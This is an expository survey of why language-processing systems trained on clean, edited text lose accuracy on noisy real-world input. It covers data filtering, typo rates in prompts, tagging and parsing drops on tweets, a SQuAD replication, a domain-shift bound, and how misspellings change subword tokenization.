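# Why language systems trained on clean text fail on noisy real-world text

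## The assumption that text is clean

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to handle human language, such as translators, search engines, spam filters and chatbots. Most of these programs learn from tidy text, and developers mostly test them on tidy text too, but their users often write untidily. *WaLLM* (Eltigani, Bin Faisal et al., 2025) quotes a question that someone typed to a chatbot on WhatsApp: "Why my gums start aching... occasionally". The question is missing an auxiliary verb and a question mark, but a human reader barely notices and still understands it.

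In this field, a *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the program's output fits a collection of examples, the *training data*. Developers then measure the result on a *test set* of examples they held back from training. A *benchmark* is a test set that many groups share so that they can compare their systems. A *tokenizer* cuts text into *tokens* for a modern language model. Each token is a unit from a fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of a word. Older systems worked with whole words and had trouble with any *out-of-vocabulary word*, one that did not occur in the training data.

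*Clean text* follows standard spelling, grammar, punctuation and formatting, as edited news does. The *clean-data assumption* is the usually unstated premise that a system's real-world input will resemble the clean text it was trained and tested on.

### What a test score estimates

Suppose that pairs of an input *x* and its correct answer *y* come from a probability distribution *P*. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong a model *f* is on one pair; the simplest gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Ideally, training would find the model with the smallest average loss over the whole of *P*:

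$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Nobody can observe all of *P*, so training minimises the average loss over the training examples. That average makes the model look better than it is, because training fitted the model to those examples. Researchers therefore measure the loss on a held-out test set. If the test pairs also come independently from *P*, their average loss is an unbiased estimate of $R_P(f)$, and a good one when the set is large. For example, at 90% accuracy on 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to large language models, where *y* is the next token.

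This argument applies only to *P*. If users send inputs from a different distribution *Q*, the error they experience is $R_Q(f)$, which can be far from $R_P(f)$ because training barely penalized mistakes on inputs that are rare under *P*. A larger test set from *P* only gives a more precise estimate of $R_P(f)$. The difference between *P* and *Q* is called a *distribution shift*, and assuming that text is clean amounts to assuming that this shift is small.

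*Noise* is a special case. Take a clean pair (*x*, *y*) and pass *x* through a corrupting process *C*, which turns it into *x′*. The correct answer stays the same, because noise by definition leaves the intended meaning recoverable by a human reader. The loss on noisy input is then

$$R_{P,C}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim C(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\ell(f(x'), y)]$$

This makes noise easier to study than most shifts. A researcher can test the same model on clean and corrupted versions of the same questions and attribute the difference in its performance to the corruption. The usual summary is the *relative drop*, which is accuracy on clean input minus accuracy on noisy input, divided by accuracy on clean input. A fall from 90% to 72% is a relative drop of 20%. *Robustness* is how much of its clean performance a system keeps on noisy input. The *noise rate* is the share of characters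 or words that are corrupt. The unit matters because one wrong letter in a ten-word sentence of fifty characters is a rate of 2% by character and 10% by word.

### Where noise comes from

| Source | Example | Unit it mostly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Typing slips | "teh" for "the" | character |
| Deliberate informal spelling | "ur", "neva", "suxx" | word |
| Second-language writing | "She suggested me to go" | sentence |
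| Speech recognition | "their" for "there", no punctuation | word and sentence |
| Scanning of printed pages | "modem" for "modern" | character |

The problems noise causes depend on which unit of text it affects. An error inside a word usually produces a string that is in no dictionary, so a program can at least detect it. Speech recognisers tend to output real words that are wrong, and a scanner can do the same when it merges two letters, reading "modern" as "modem". Sentence-level noise may leave every word correctly spelled but disrupt the word order, grammatical words or punctuation.

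*Natural noise* consists of errors and variants that people or machines produce in ordinary use, which researchers collect from edit histories, learner essays, posts or transcripts. *Synthetic noise* consists of errors that a program inserts into clean text, so researchers know the original and the exact noise rate. For natural noise, someone usually has to reconstruct the original, and sometimes no clean original ever existed.

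The idea that noisy text is a clean sentence altered by some corrupting process fits informal spelling worst. In *What to do about bad language on the internet*, Eisenstein (2013) collected tweets by well-known people, including "Ya ur website suxx bro" from the comedian Sarah Silverman and "dats why pluto is pluto it can neva b a star" from the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. He cited two studies against one popular explanation, that such writers cannot spell. Drouin and Davis (2009) found no significant difference in literacy scores between people who did and did not use non-standard vocabulary in text messages. The students studied by Tagliamonte and Denis (2008) mixed formal and informal forms in instant messages with a control that an unskilled writer would lack.

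Another explanation was Twitter's length limit, then 140 characters. If writers shortened words to save space, the short forms should appear mostly in messages close to the limit. Eisenstein checked one million English tweets and found the reverse. Messages with "about" averaged 88.9 characters, while those with "bout" averaged 74.5. For "going" and "goin", the averages were 82.7 and 72.2. Three other common shortenings followed the same pattern, and the gaps were much larger than the one or two letters saved. He allowed that the limit might still have an indirect effect, by making short forms respectable or habitual, but that would not explain why people use them in some messages and not in others.

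Some of the remaining variation comes from keyboards, since phones and web browsers encourage different typing habits. Some forms convey tone, as when "lol" marks a remark as a joke or a stretched "coooolllllll" signals feeling. Others mark region, age or group, or transcribe speech, as "finna" does for "fixing to". Silverman's "suxx" and "bro" belong to a persona she is putting on, and the standard spelling would lose the joke. "Suxx" is therefore not an error, but it still counts as noise. Noise, as used above, means distance from the text the system learned from, regardless of the writer's competence.

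### How newspaper text became the standard

The habit of treating edited text as the normal case can be traced in part to the Penn Treebank, a collection of 4.5 million words from the University of Pennsylvania. *Lexicons and grammars for language processing* (2026) describes how annotators marked the part of speech of every word and, for part of the collection, the grammatical structure of each sentence. One example begins "Battle-tested Japanese industrial managers here always buck up nervous newcomers". In the 1990s, *CLiFF Notes*, the research notes of the laboratory that built the collection, called it a national resource that would serve as training material and as a reference standard for evaluation. The collection's best-known part was about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*.

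In 1995 David Magerman trained a parser (a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence) on sections 02 to 21 of the newspaper text, about 40,000 sentences, and tested it on the 1,920 sentences of section 00. *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing* records that human annotators had already divided the text into words and sentences, so the parser did not have to do this itself. Other researchers settled on section 23 for testing, and by 2002 a footnote in *Bootstrapping Structure into Language* noted that this section had "informally developed into the test section". Scores from this arrangement were valid estimates of $R_P$. But *P* was one American business newspaper, and when researchers later ran such tools on tweets, accuracy fell sharply.

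Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, argued that the choice of newspaper text as NLP's standard was mostly a historical coincidence, due more to the resources available than to any property of the language. Journalists are trained writers who follow a codified norm, and their text was available when the field turned to statistical methods. Plank suggested that if NLP had started in the 2010s, social media might have become the standard and the clipped grammar of headlines might have been considered "bad language". She also argued that text which is hard for programs need not be hard for annotators, so edited text is not necessarily easier to annotate, though she conceded that very little work had separated the two kinds of difficulty.

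Plank also stated the assumption more generally. A dataset is a sample from P(X, Y | V), where V stands for hidden factors such as dialect, topic, medium and the writer's age. Changing the source changes V, usually in several respects at once. Measured against the *Wall Street Journal* training data, one sample of Twitter text had an out-of-vocabulary rate of 28% and another 52%, compared with 20% for held-out text from the newspaper. Twitter is therefore not a single distribution, and a system that works on one sample may fail on another. Every source has this problem, and Plank advised researchers to know the biases of their data and to collect data with many different biases.

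### Where the assumption survives in large language models

In *pretraining*, their first training stage, large language models learn mostly from web text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Raw web text contains every kind of noise in the table above, but developers apply filters before training that make it cleaner.

A common filter is a small classifier. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes training one to tell reference text of "high quality", such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages. The classifier then scores every page by its resemblance to the reference text, and developers keep those above a cut-off. The resulting DCLM-Baseline dataset retains about 1% of the original crawl, according to Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. Simpler rules run before the classifier. One requires at least two occurrences of words from a list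 of eight: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". O'Neal's sentence about Pluto contains none of them.

Some current filters score spelling directly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, had the model GPT-4o grade 500,000 web documents on nine qualities, then trained a smaller model to reproduce the grades for billions more. One quality, writing, covers spelling, grammar and punctuation on a scale from 0 to 3. A document gets a 1 if it has multiple obvious errors that interrupt reading but remains "generally readable and understandable", which is close to the definition of noise. The filter removes any document below the threshold on writing, coherence, completeness or safety, and this cut the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. Bad spelling accounts for only some of that loss, and a grade of 2 still allows small mistakes, so the filter reduces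 misspelled text without eliminating it.

Other developers combine several methods. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a classifier that removes garbled, repetitive or incoherent text, followed by a score for educational value. The later phases of training keep only the top 50% and then the top 35% of documents. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting English web pages into fine quality tiers and weighting them so that text from the better tiers appears more often in training. Anthropic publishes less detail. Its June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5* mentions cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification".

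"Quality" in this work has a narrow meaning. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, which is itself a stand-in for benchmark scores. Style strongly affects this prediction. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. The average score from the widely used FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale that runs to 5. With each of three classifiers, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages passed the usual cut-off only after rewriting. The rewriting may also have altered the content slightly, so the figures are approximate, but scores from all three classifiers moved in the same direction.

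The filters also remove language that contains no errors. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 automatic filters on web text in African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English, and on text in the mainstream variety. Thirteen were more likely to discard the African American Language text. Among the corpora they examined, African American Language made up 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 and 0.0009% in the heavily filtered FineWeb-Edu.

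Filtering training text does not always help. Mohri and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models of about 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample, given enough training steps. This weakens the case for filtering but hardly challenges the assumption that text is clean, because the researchers measured success mainly by how well the models predicted text from three tidy collections: filtered web pages, educational pages and synthetic articles. The result does not show whether the models trained on unfiltered text also handle noisy input better.

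After pretraining, developers train a model on examples of instructions and good responses. These examples are often even tidier than the pretraining text because experts or other models wrote them. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) compared such collections with about a million real conversations. User messages in Alpaca, a collection with model-generated prompts, averaged 20 tokens and were all in English, while those in the real conversations averaged 296 tokens and came in 68 languages. Model-written messages also contain fewer mistakes. In the chat rooms of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), human participants made about twice as many spelling errors as the AI agents, although one model came close to the human rate. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) recommends that programs that imitate users for testing reproduce people's grammatical mistakes.

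Benchmarks reinforce the assumption that text is clean. MMLU, one of the most common, consists of proofread questions from academic exams. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, groups its benchmarks into clusters for mathematics, code, science and general knowledge, and describes using the scores of small trial models to decide what data to train on. No cluster is devoted to misspelled or informal input, so a change in the data that made the model worse at reading such input could go unnoticed.

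### How often real prompts contain errors

The most-cited estimate comes from *PromptSet* (Pister, Paul and colleagues, 2024), which collected more than 61,000 distinct prompts, the written instructions that programmers send to language models, from open-source Python code. A spelling checker flagged nearly 28,000 errors in the English prompts. Many were names or programming terms, so the researchers dropped capitalised words and words with underscores, which left 16,989. Two researchers then checked 200 of these by hand and judged 33% to 40% to be real mistakes. Extrapolation from this sample gives a typo in roughly one prompt in eight.

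That figure is rough, with errors that make it both too high and too low. It was calculated as if each typo were in a different prompt, so it overcounts when one prompt has several. The checker also misses typos that produce another real word, such as "form" for "from", which lowers the figure. And programmers saved these prompts in files and ran them repeatedly, so they had more chances to correct them than people have with a message on a phone.

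In the WhatsApp study, 9% of typed queries contained spelling errors and 11% were lists of keywords instead of sentences. The sample was small, with 96 people from Pakistan, Sudan and African communities in the United States, and about 6% of users sent 80% of the hand-coded queries. Both estimates count messages with at least one error, not errors per word or per character, so they can't be compared directly with an experiment that corrupts, say, 10% of words.

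Pister and colleagues also found that about a third of the prompts (33.5%) began or ended with stray white space, which readers can't see. OpenAI's documentation at the time warned that trailing spaces can disrupt how text is split into tokens and make a model's answers worse.

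## What systems trained on edited text lose on other text

In the early 2010s, several research groups applied language tools trained on newspaper text to tweets. Eisenstein gathered the best-known results. Stanford's part-of-speech tagger scored 97% on the *Wall Street Journal* and 85% on tweets. The F-measure of Stanford's named-entity recogniser fell from 86% to 44%, and four parsers each lost at least ten percentage points. These figures did much to expose the clean-data assumption, but two of the three comparisons were between unlike things.

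### Tagging, names and grammar on Twitter

A part-of-speech tagger labels every word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. The 85% comes from *Part-of-Speech Tagging for Twitter* (Gimpel, Schneider and colleagues, 2011), which introduced a set of 25 tags for tweets, including special ones for hashtags, emoticons and web addresses. The published Stanford tagger did not produce these tags, so the team retrained it on 1,000 labelled tweets before testing it. The score therefore reflects some training on Twitter, though very little. A person who labelled 72 of the tweets from scratch matched the reference tags on only 92.2% of words, which suggests that 97% was an unrealistic target for tweets.

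The drop is larger for a tagger trained only on news. In *Named Entity Recognition in Tweets*, Ritter, Clark and colleagues (2011) ran the unmodified Stanford tagger on 800 tweets and measured 80% accuracy. That is lower than the roughly 90% that a program scores on edited text by giving every word its most frequent tag.

Named-entity recognition means finding the names in a text and sorting them into types such as person, place and organisation. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because most words are not names. The F-measure (or F1) uses two other quantities: precision, the share of the program's answers that are right, and recall, the share of the true names that it finds. It is their harmonic mean:

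$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On tweets, the Stanford recogniser had a precision of 62% and a recall of 35%, which gives an F-measure of 44%. That score counts a name as correct if the program marked the right words, even if it gave the name the wrong type. When Ritter and colleagues also required the right type, the F-measure was 29%. The 86% on news required both, so the comparable drop was from 86% to 29%, larger than the well-known drop from 86% to 44%.

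Capital letters caused much of the trouble. In edited English a capital in mid-sentence usually marks a name, and recognisers trained on news rely on this. Of the tweets that Ritter and colleagues collected, 8% had no capitals, and other writers used capitals for emphasis. One tweet began "Yess! Yess! Its official Nintendo announced today". The recogniser labelled each "Yess" as an organisation and the first "Nintendo" as a place.

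The results for parsers are the best supported. Foster, Çetinoğlu and colleagues trained four parsers on the usual *Wall Street Journal* sections in *From News to Comment* (2011) and tested them on held-out news, posts from a football forum and tweets. The scores below are labelled attachment scores, the percentage of words that the parser linked to the correct word in the sentence with the correct grammatical label.

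| Parser | News | Football forum | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 90.5 | 79.8 | 68.9 |
| Brown | 91.5 | 82.0 | 71.4 |
| Malt | 88.0 | 76.1 | 67.3 |
| MST | 88.8 | 76.4 | 68.1 |

All four systems lost 20 points or more on tweets, even though the tweets had shorter sentences than the forum posts and short sentences are normally easier to parse. The losses increased with the share of words that never occurred in the training data, which was 2.8% for news, 6.8% for the forum and 16.6% for tweets.

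A companion paper by the same team, *#hardtoparse* (2011), traced part of the loss to the tagger. The Malt parser works from the output of a tagger, SVMTool, whose accuracy fell from 96.3% on news to 84.1% on tweets. With correct tags, the parser's score rose from 67.3% to 78.3% on tweets but by only two points on news, so about half of the 20-point loss came from the tagger. In the tweet "i heart beltran", SVMTool labelled "heart" as a noun, and the parser then built a sentence with no verb. The other half of the loss remained even with perfect tags, so the grammar of tweets was also a problem.

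### Plank's test of the unknown-word explanation

The obvious explanation for these drops is that tweets contain many words the system has never seen. Plank tested this explanation in 2016 on a wider range of text. She trained two taggers on the *Wall Street Journal*: TnT, an older statistical design, and Bilty, a neural network that reads the sentence in both directions. She tested them on emails and web answers, two sets of tweets, reviews by writers under 35 and over 45, and, as an extreme case, three other languages. These are the results for the best version of Bilty, which uses the letters inside each word as well as the whole word.

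| Test text | Accuracy (%) | Out-of-vocabulary rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 97.85 | 20 |
| Web answers | 91.93 | 27 |
| Emails | 92.20 | 29 |
| Tweets from Foster and colleagues | 92.26 | 28 |
| Tweets from Gimpel and colleagues | 67.16 | 52 |
| Reviews, writers under 35 | 86.53 | 20 |
| Reviews, writers over 45 | 87.70 | 22 |
| Danish | 38.00 | 89 |
| Portuguese | 47.33 | 93 |
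| Swedish | 37.09 | 92 |

(Foster and colleagues put the unknown share of held-out news at 2.8%, not 20%, so the two studies must count differently, and the rates are only comparable within one study.)

TnT did slightly worse overall but lost accuracy on the same test sets. The two taggers' scores had a correlation of 0.95 across the test sets, so the losses come mainly from the text and the training data, not from either tagger's design.

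The two Twitter scores are 25 points apart, probably in part because the two groups prepared their tweets differently. Foster and colleagues drew theirs from 50 themes such as politics and sport, replaced every username and link with a standard placeholder, and removed tweets that were only a link. Gimpel and colleagues took a random sample of one day's tweets and kept usernames, links and emoticons. About 12% of their tokens belong to categories that exist only online. Plank also compared the order of parts of speech in her test sets. The sample from Foster and colleagues was the closest to the newspaper, while the one from Gimpel and colleagues contained many unusual sequences.

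Plank's coarse tags also leave some errors uncounted because they put proper and common nouns in one category. Confusing the two was SVMTool's most frequent mistake on tweets. This helps explain how a tagger could score 92% on tweets from a collection where SVMTool, using finer tags, scored 84%.

The negative correlation between accuracy and the out-of-vocabulary rate depended on four of the ten test sets, the three foreign languages and the difficult Twitter sample, which sit at the extreme end of both scales. Across all ten sets the correlation was -0.70, which is statistically significant and consistent with the unknown-word explanation. Without those four it was 0.23, which is not significant (p = 0.66) and has the opposite sign from what that explanation predicts. Six data points are too few to show that unknown words don't matter, and Plank still considered them a major cause of the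 drops.

The reviews are better evidence that unknown words are not the only cause of errors. Their out-of-vocabulary rates, 20% and 22%, were about the same as for held-out news, yet accuracy was 10 to 11 points lower. The tagger was mislabelling words it had seen before. Accuracy was slightly lower for younger writers than for older ones, and the younger writers' sequences of parts of speech were harder to predict.

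### The SQuAD replication

Tagging and parsing are intermediate steps that few users see. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) measured the same kind of drop on question answering, a task closer to real use, in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) pairs Wikipedia paragraphs with questions whose answers are phrases in the paragraph. F1 on this task measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of a human answer.

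The researchers built four new test sets. One used Wikipedia articles from the same list as the original, in their versions from around June 2016, when SQuAD appeared. The others used *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The researchers matched the length of the passages to SQuAD's. Crowd workers then wrote and answered questions using the original instructions, interface and time limits, with pay adjusted for inflation. Each set had between about 7,900 and 10,100 questions. The researchers then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new sets, exactly as other groups had submitted them.

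The new Wikipedia set was a check on the method, and it also tested whether models had become fitted to the SQuAD questions that researchers had been using for years by 2020. Scores on the new Wikipedia questions differed from the old ones by 1.5 points on average, so the models had not become fitted to the old questions. Since the procedure gave nearly the same scores on the same kind of text, the larger drops on other sources must come from the text. The models lost an average of 3.8 points on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon.

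To check whether Reddit posts and reviews are just harder to answer questions about, the researchers practised on 500 SQuAD questions and then answered about 1,000 from each test set themselves. If the texts were vague, or the crowd workers had written worse questions about them, human readers would lose points too, and the models' drop would not be evidence of a weakness in the models. The researchers lost 0.1 points on the *New York Times*, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. They also lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia set, so most of their small loss on Amazon probably comes from the new questions and not the reviews.

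The comparison is clearest for XLNet, the best model on the original test, because it matched the human score of 95.1 there. On Amazon reviews, the humans scored 92.1 and XLNet scored 81.7. The human score shows that readers who were not limited to SQuAD's training examples could find the answers in the reviews, but it does not show why the models did worse. The humans were graduate students, who have read plenty of online reviews, while the models had learned the task only from Wikipedia.

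The researchers tested whether measurable differences between the test sets explained the drops. Questions that need outside knowledge to match them to differently worded text made up 8% of a SQuAD sample, but 20% on Reddit and 19% on Amazon. Adjusting the expected scores for this difference explained almost none of the drop. Differences in answer types and in the grammatical distance between question and passage explained only a small part.

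Models that scored higher on SQuAD lost fewer points on Amazon reviews. AllenNLP BiDAF, which scored 77.2 on SQuAD, lost 21.0 points, while BERT lost 11.9 and a variant of XLNet lost 9.2. The gap between models and human readers was still wide.

### A bound on the loss

Learning theory has a general result about such drops. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the error of a two-way classifier, such as a spam filter, when it moves from its training distribution *P* to a new distribution *Q*. With $R_P(f)$ and $R_Q(f)$ as the error rates of model *f* on the two distributions,

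$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) + \lambda$$

The term *d*(*P*, *Q*) is a distance between the two kinds of text, as seen by the class *H* of models under consideration. Take any two models in *H* and compare how often they disagree with each other on *P* and on *Q*. The distance is twice the largest difference that any pair can produce:

$$d(P,Q) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim P}[h(x)\ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big|$$

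The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, on *P* and *Q* together, that any single model in *H* can achieve.

The proof compares *f* with the best joint model, *h*\*. Whenever *f* is wrong on an example from *Q*, either *h*\* is wrong too or the two models disagree. So the error of *f* on *Q* is at most the error of *h*\* on *Q* plus the rate at which they disagree there. By the definition of the distance, that rate is at most their disagreement rate on *P* plus half of *d*. They can disagree on *P* only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors on *P*. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

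The bound separates two reasons why a model might fail on new text. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both kinds of text. If λ is small, some model does well on both, and the distance between the two kinds of text is what matters. Noise, by definition, leaves the correct answer unchanged, so λ should be small for any class of models flexible enough to handle both versions. The bound also helps explain Plank's reviews, because the distance depends on whether models behave differently on the two kinds of text, which can happen even when the vocabulary is much the same.

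The bound is nearly useless as a forecast, though. Suppose a filter makes 3% errors on its old email, and two models in its class disagree on 5% of the old messages and 45% of the new ones. Half the distance is then at least 40 points, so the bound is at least 43%, while the filter's real error on the new email might be 4%. The distance is defined by the worst pair of models in the class, and those may be models that no training run would ever produce. With a large neural network, the class contains so many different models that the bound can easily exceed 100%.

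The terms are also hard to measure. Ben-David and colleagues showed that, in principle, the distance can be estimated from unlabelled samples by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. But finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most model classes, and *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) says the distance is hard to estimate in practice because it requires a search for the worst case. Measuring λ requires correct answers for the new text, which developers usually lack. They tend to assume λ is small, but *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) warns against ignoring it, since methods that alter the model's internal representation of the text to bring the two sources closer also change λ.

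### Noise, topic and variety

Ritter and colleagues quote the tweet "watchng american dad". The missing letter in "watchng" is noise. "American Dad" is a television series that a business newspaper rarely mentions, so it reflects a difference in topic. The writer left out "I'm", which is normal in casual messages and belongs to the writer's variety of language. The missing capitals could count as either noise or variety. A tagger could fail on this tweet for any of these reasons, and a single accuracy figure for Twitter combines errors from all of them.

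Unknown words also have more than one cause. Ritter and colleagues found more than 50 spellings of "tomorrow" in their tweets, including "2moro" and "tmrw". They also found that 30% of the names people mentioned were missing from Freebase, a large public database of people, places and things. Some were misspelled or abbreviated, but others were too new, such as a recently released video game. An out-of-vocabulary count doesn't distinguish typing errors from correctly spelled product names, though correcting the spelling would help only with the errors.

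Variety can cause errors even in text with no unusual words or mistakes. Plank cites a finding that imperatives, such as "call before you visit", are about a hundred times more common in a collection of English web text than in newswire. Such differences may partly explain the lower scores on reviews. Topic and variety can also change the right answer, which noise by definition cannot. For example, Gimpel and colleagues kept "ima" (for "I'm gonna") as one word with its own tag, whereas standard annotation would split it.

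Of the studies above, the SQuAD replication controlled the most variables, because it kept the questions, workers and procedure the same. But Reddit posts differ from Wikipedia articles in subject, tone, grammar and spelling, so the 14-point drop reflects all of these differences. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) makes a related criticism of later robustness tests, many of which rely on an assumed difference between the test and training text without measuring its size.

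*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of language models as graders, compares two versions of the same informal text that differ only in their sentence endings. One version uses social-media fillers, and the other uses particles such as "lah" (Singapore) or "yaar" (India). If the results match, the particular dialect markers are not responsible for any effect on the grades.

### Whether the gap remains

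Newer systems have closed most of the gap on the tasks that first exposed the problem. *HUMAID-NER* (2026), which presents a collection of disaster tweets, cites the earlier drop in tagging from 97% to 80% and notes that the gap "narrowed considerably" with fine-tuned transformers, neural networks that learn from a very large body of text and then train further on labelled examples for one task.

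Web text also isn't inherently hard to parse, since a parser trained on it does about as well as older parsers did on news. *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing* (2025) lists results on the English Web Treebank, the source of Plank's emails and web answers. UDPipe 2.0, which was trained on this kind of text, tags 97.5% of words correctly and has a labelled attachment score of 91.5%. In 2011 the best of the four parsers also scored 91.5%, but on the newspaper text it was trained on. The two grammatical schemes differ, so the match is only approximate.

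Large language models can work without task-specific training. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) gave 48 models written instructions for nine tasks in English. The models' answers agreed closely with the reference labels on several tasks, including some on historical, non-standardised varieties of English. The instructions for tagging parts of speech in Late Modern English included the complete list of tags and many examples, which is more help than a bare question would give. Slang is also less of an obstacle than it was. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models could tell if posts containing possible drug terms were really about drugs, and all four did very well.

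Scores on some social-media tasks remain low, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to informal writing. *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition* (2025) tests models on finding phrases about the clinical and social effects of drug use in informal posts. The best fine-tuned model had an F1 of only 0.61, but the task is also difficult because deciding what counts as a social effect takes judgement. Versions of BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical text, generally did worse than the other fine-tuned models, and the paper suggests that BioBERT's specialised knowledge may not transfer well to casual language.

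*Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) tested models on questions about large sets of social-media posts. The models did well when asked whether something occurred in the posts and poorly when they had to compare or calculate. Beyond 500 posts, standard open-weights models got much worse on every kind of task. Counting over hundreds of documents is hard in edited text too. Both tests used only social-media posts, with no matching set of edited text, so their results can't be compared with the 14 points that the SQuAD models lost on Reddit.

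## How one wrong letter changes the tokens a model reads

Out-of-vocabulary words were a problem for the older taggers, but most current language models have none, because their tokenizers can build any word from smaller pieces called *subwords*. This helps with rare but correctly spelled words, whose pieces may be familiar, but it helps less with misspellings, because one wrong letter can change every piece.

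### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

A token used to be a typographic unit that roughly matched a word, according to the survey *Between words and characters* (2021). Current tokenizers still find those units first, but then split many of them into smaller pieces.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is a common way to split text into tokens. It starts with single characters, or with bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large collection of text, joins them into a new unit and adds that unit to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

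Suppose the training text consists of "the" ten times, "then" four times, "hen" three times and "ten" twice. The first three merges are:

| Merge | Pair | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 17 | t·he, t·he·n, he·n, t·e·n |
| 2 | t + he | 14 | the, the·n, he·n, t·e·n |
| 3 | the + n | 4 | the, then, he·n, t·e·n |

The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order. The word "the" becomes one token. In "teh", no "h" comes right before an "e", so none of the merges applies and the word stays as three tokens.

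A real tokenizer makes tens or hundreds of thousands of merges. Frequent words end up as single tokens and rarer words stay in pieces. Which words are frequent depends on the text used to train the tokenizer. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokenizer trained on web pages full of "teh" is more likely to give the typo its own token than one trained on highly edited text, where it is rare. The clean-data assumption can therefore affect a system before the model itself is trained.

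*Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes two other methods for choosing the pieces. WordPiece, which BERT (2018) uses, merges the pair that most raises the probability of the training text. Unigram starts with a large set of candidate pieces and prunes it.

Every token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The model learns these embeddings in training, and its input consists of them rather than the letters. Even a word and its own pieces can have nearly unrelated embeddings. When Chai and colleagues compared "import" with "im" and "port", the cosine similarity was 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

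Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so "hello" with a space in front and "hello" without one are different tokens. A stray space at the end of a saved prompt can therefore do harm, because the prompt already contains the space that would normally begin the next token.

### What a typo does to the pieces

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) inserted random letters into short definitions such as "a young swan". The tokenizer has a single token for "young", but it splits "youneg" into "you" and "neg", so the model receives two tokens that have nothing to do with age. Models can often recover the intended word from these tokens and the ones around them.

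The damage depends on the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues list what several of them do with "doctro":

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | doctor | doc, ##tro |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct, ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| ByT5 | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

The "##" marks a piece that continues a word. The first three tokenizers replace one familiar token with two or three others. ByT5 reads single bytes, so it gets the same six units with the last two swapped.

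The tokens also depend on the kind of error. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) shows three typos in "development", which is normally a single token. Dropping the "p" gives "de", "vel", "oment". Swapping two letters to make "develpoment" gives "de", "vel", "p", "oment". Adding an "f" gives "dev", "elf", "op", "ment", where "elf" is an unrelated word. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) reports a similar case in BERT, which always takes the longest piece that matches the start of the word. "Natuee", a typo for "nature", becomes "nat", "##ue", "##e", and "nat" is an English word for a supporter of national independence.

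Some typos barely change the tokens. BERT splits "robustness" into "robust" and "##ness", and the misspelling "robustnesss" only adds "##s". Other errors can lead to wrong answers without splitting a word into more tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is". Both words are single tokens, yet the change made 6 of their 14 models answer wrongly. In Turkish, an error can even split a word into more meaningful pieces. The tokenizers of BLOOM and Gemma 2 split the correct "saatteki" into "sa", "atte", "ki", but the misspelled "saatdeki" into "saat", "de", "ki", where "saat" means "hour".

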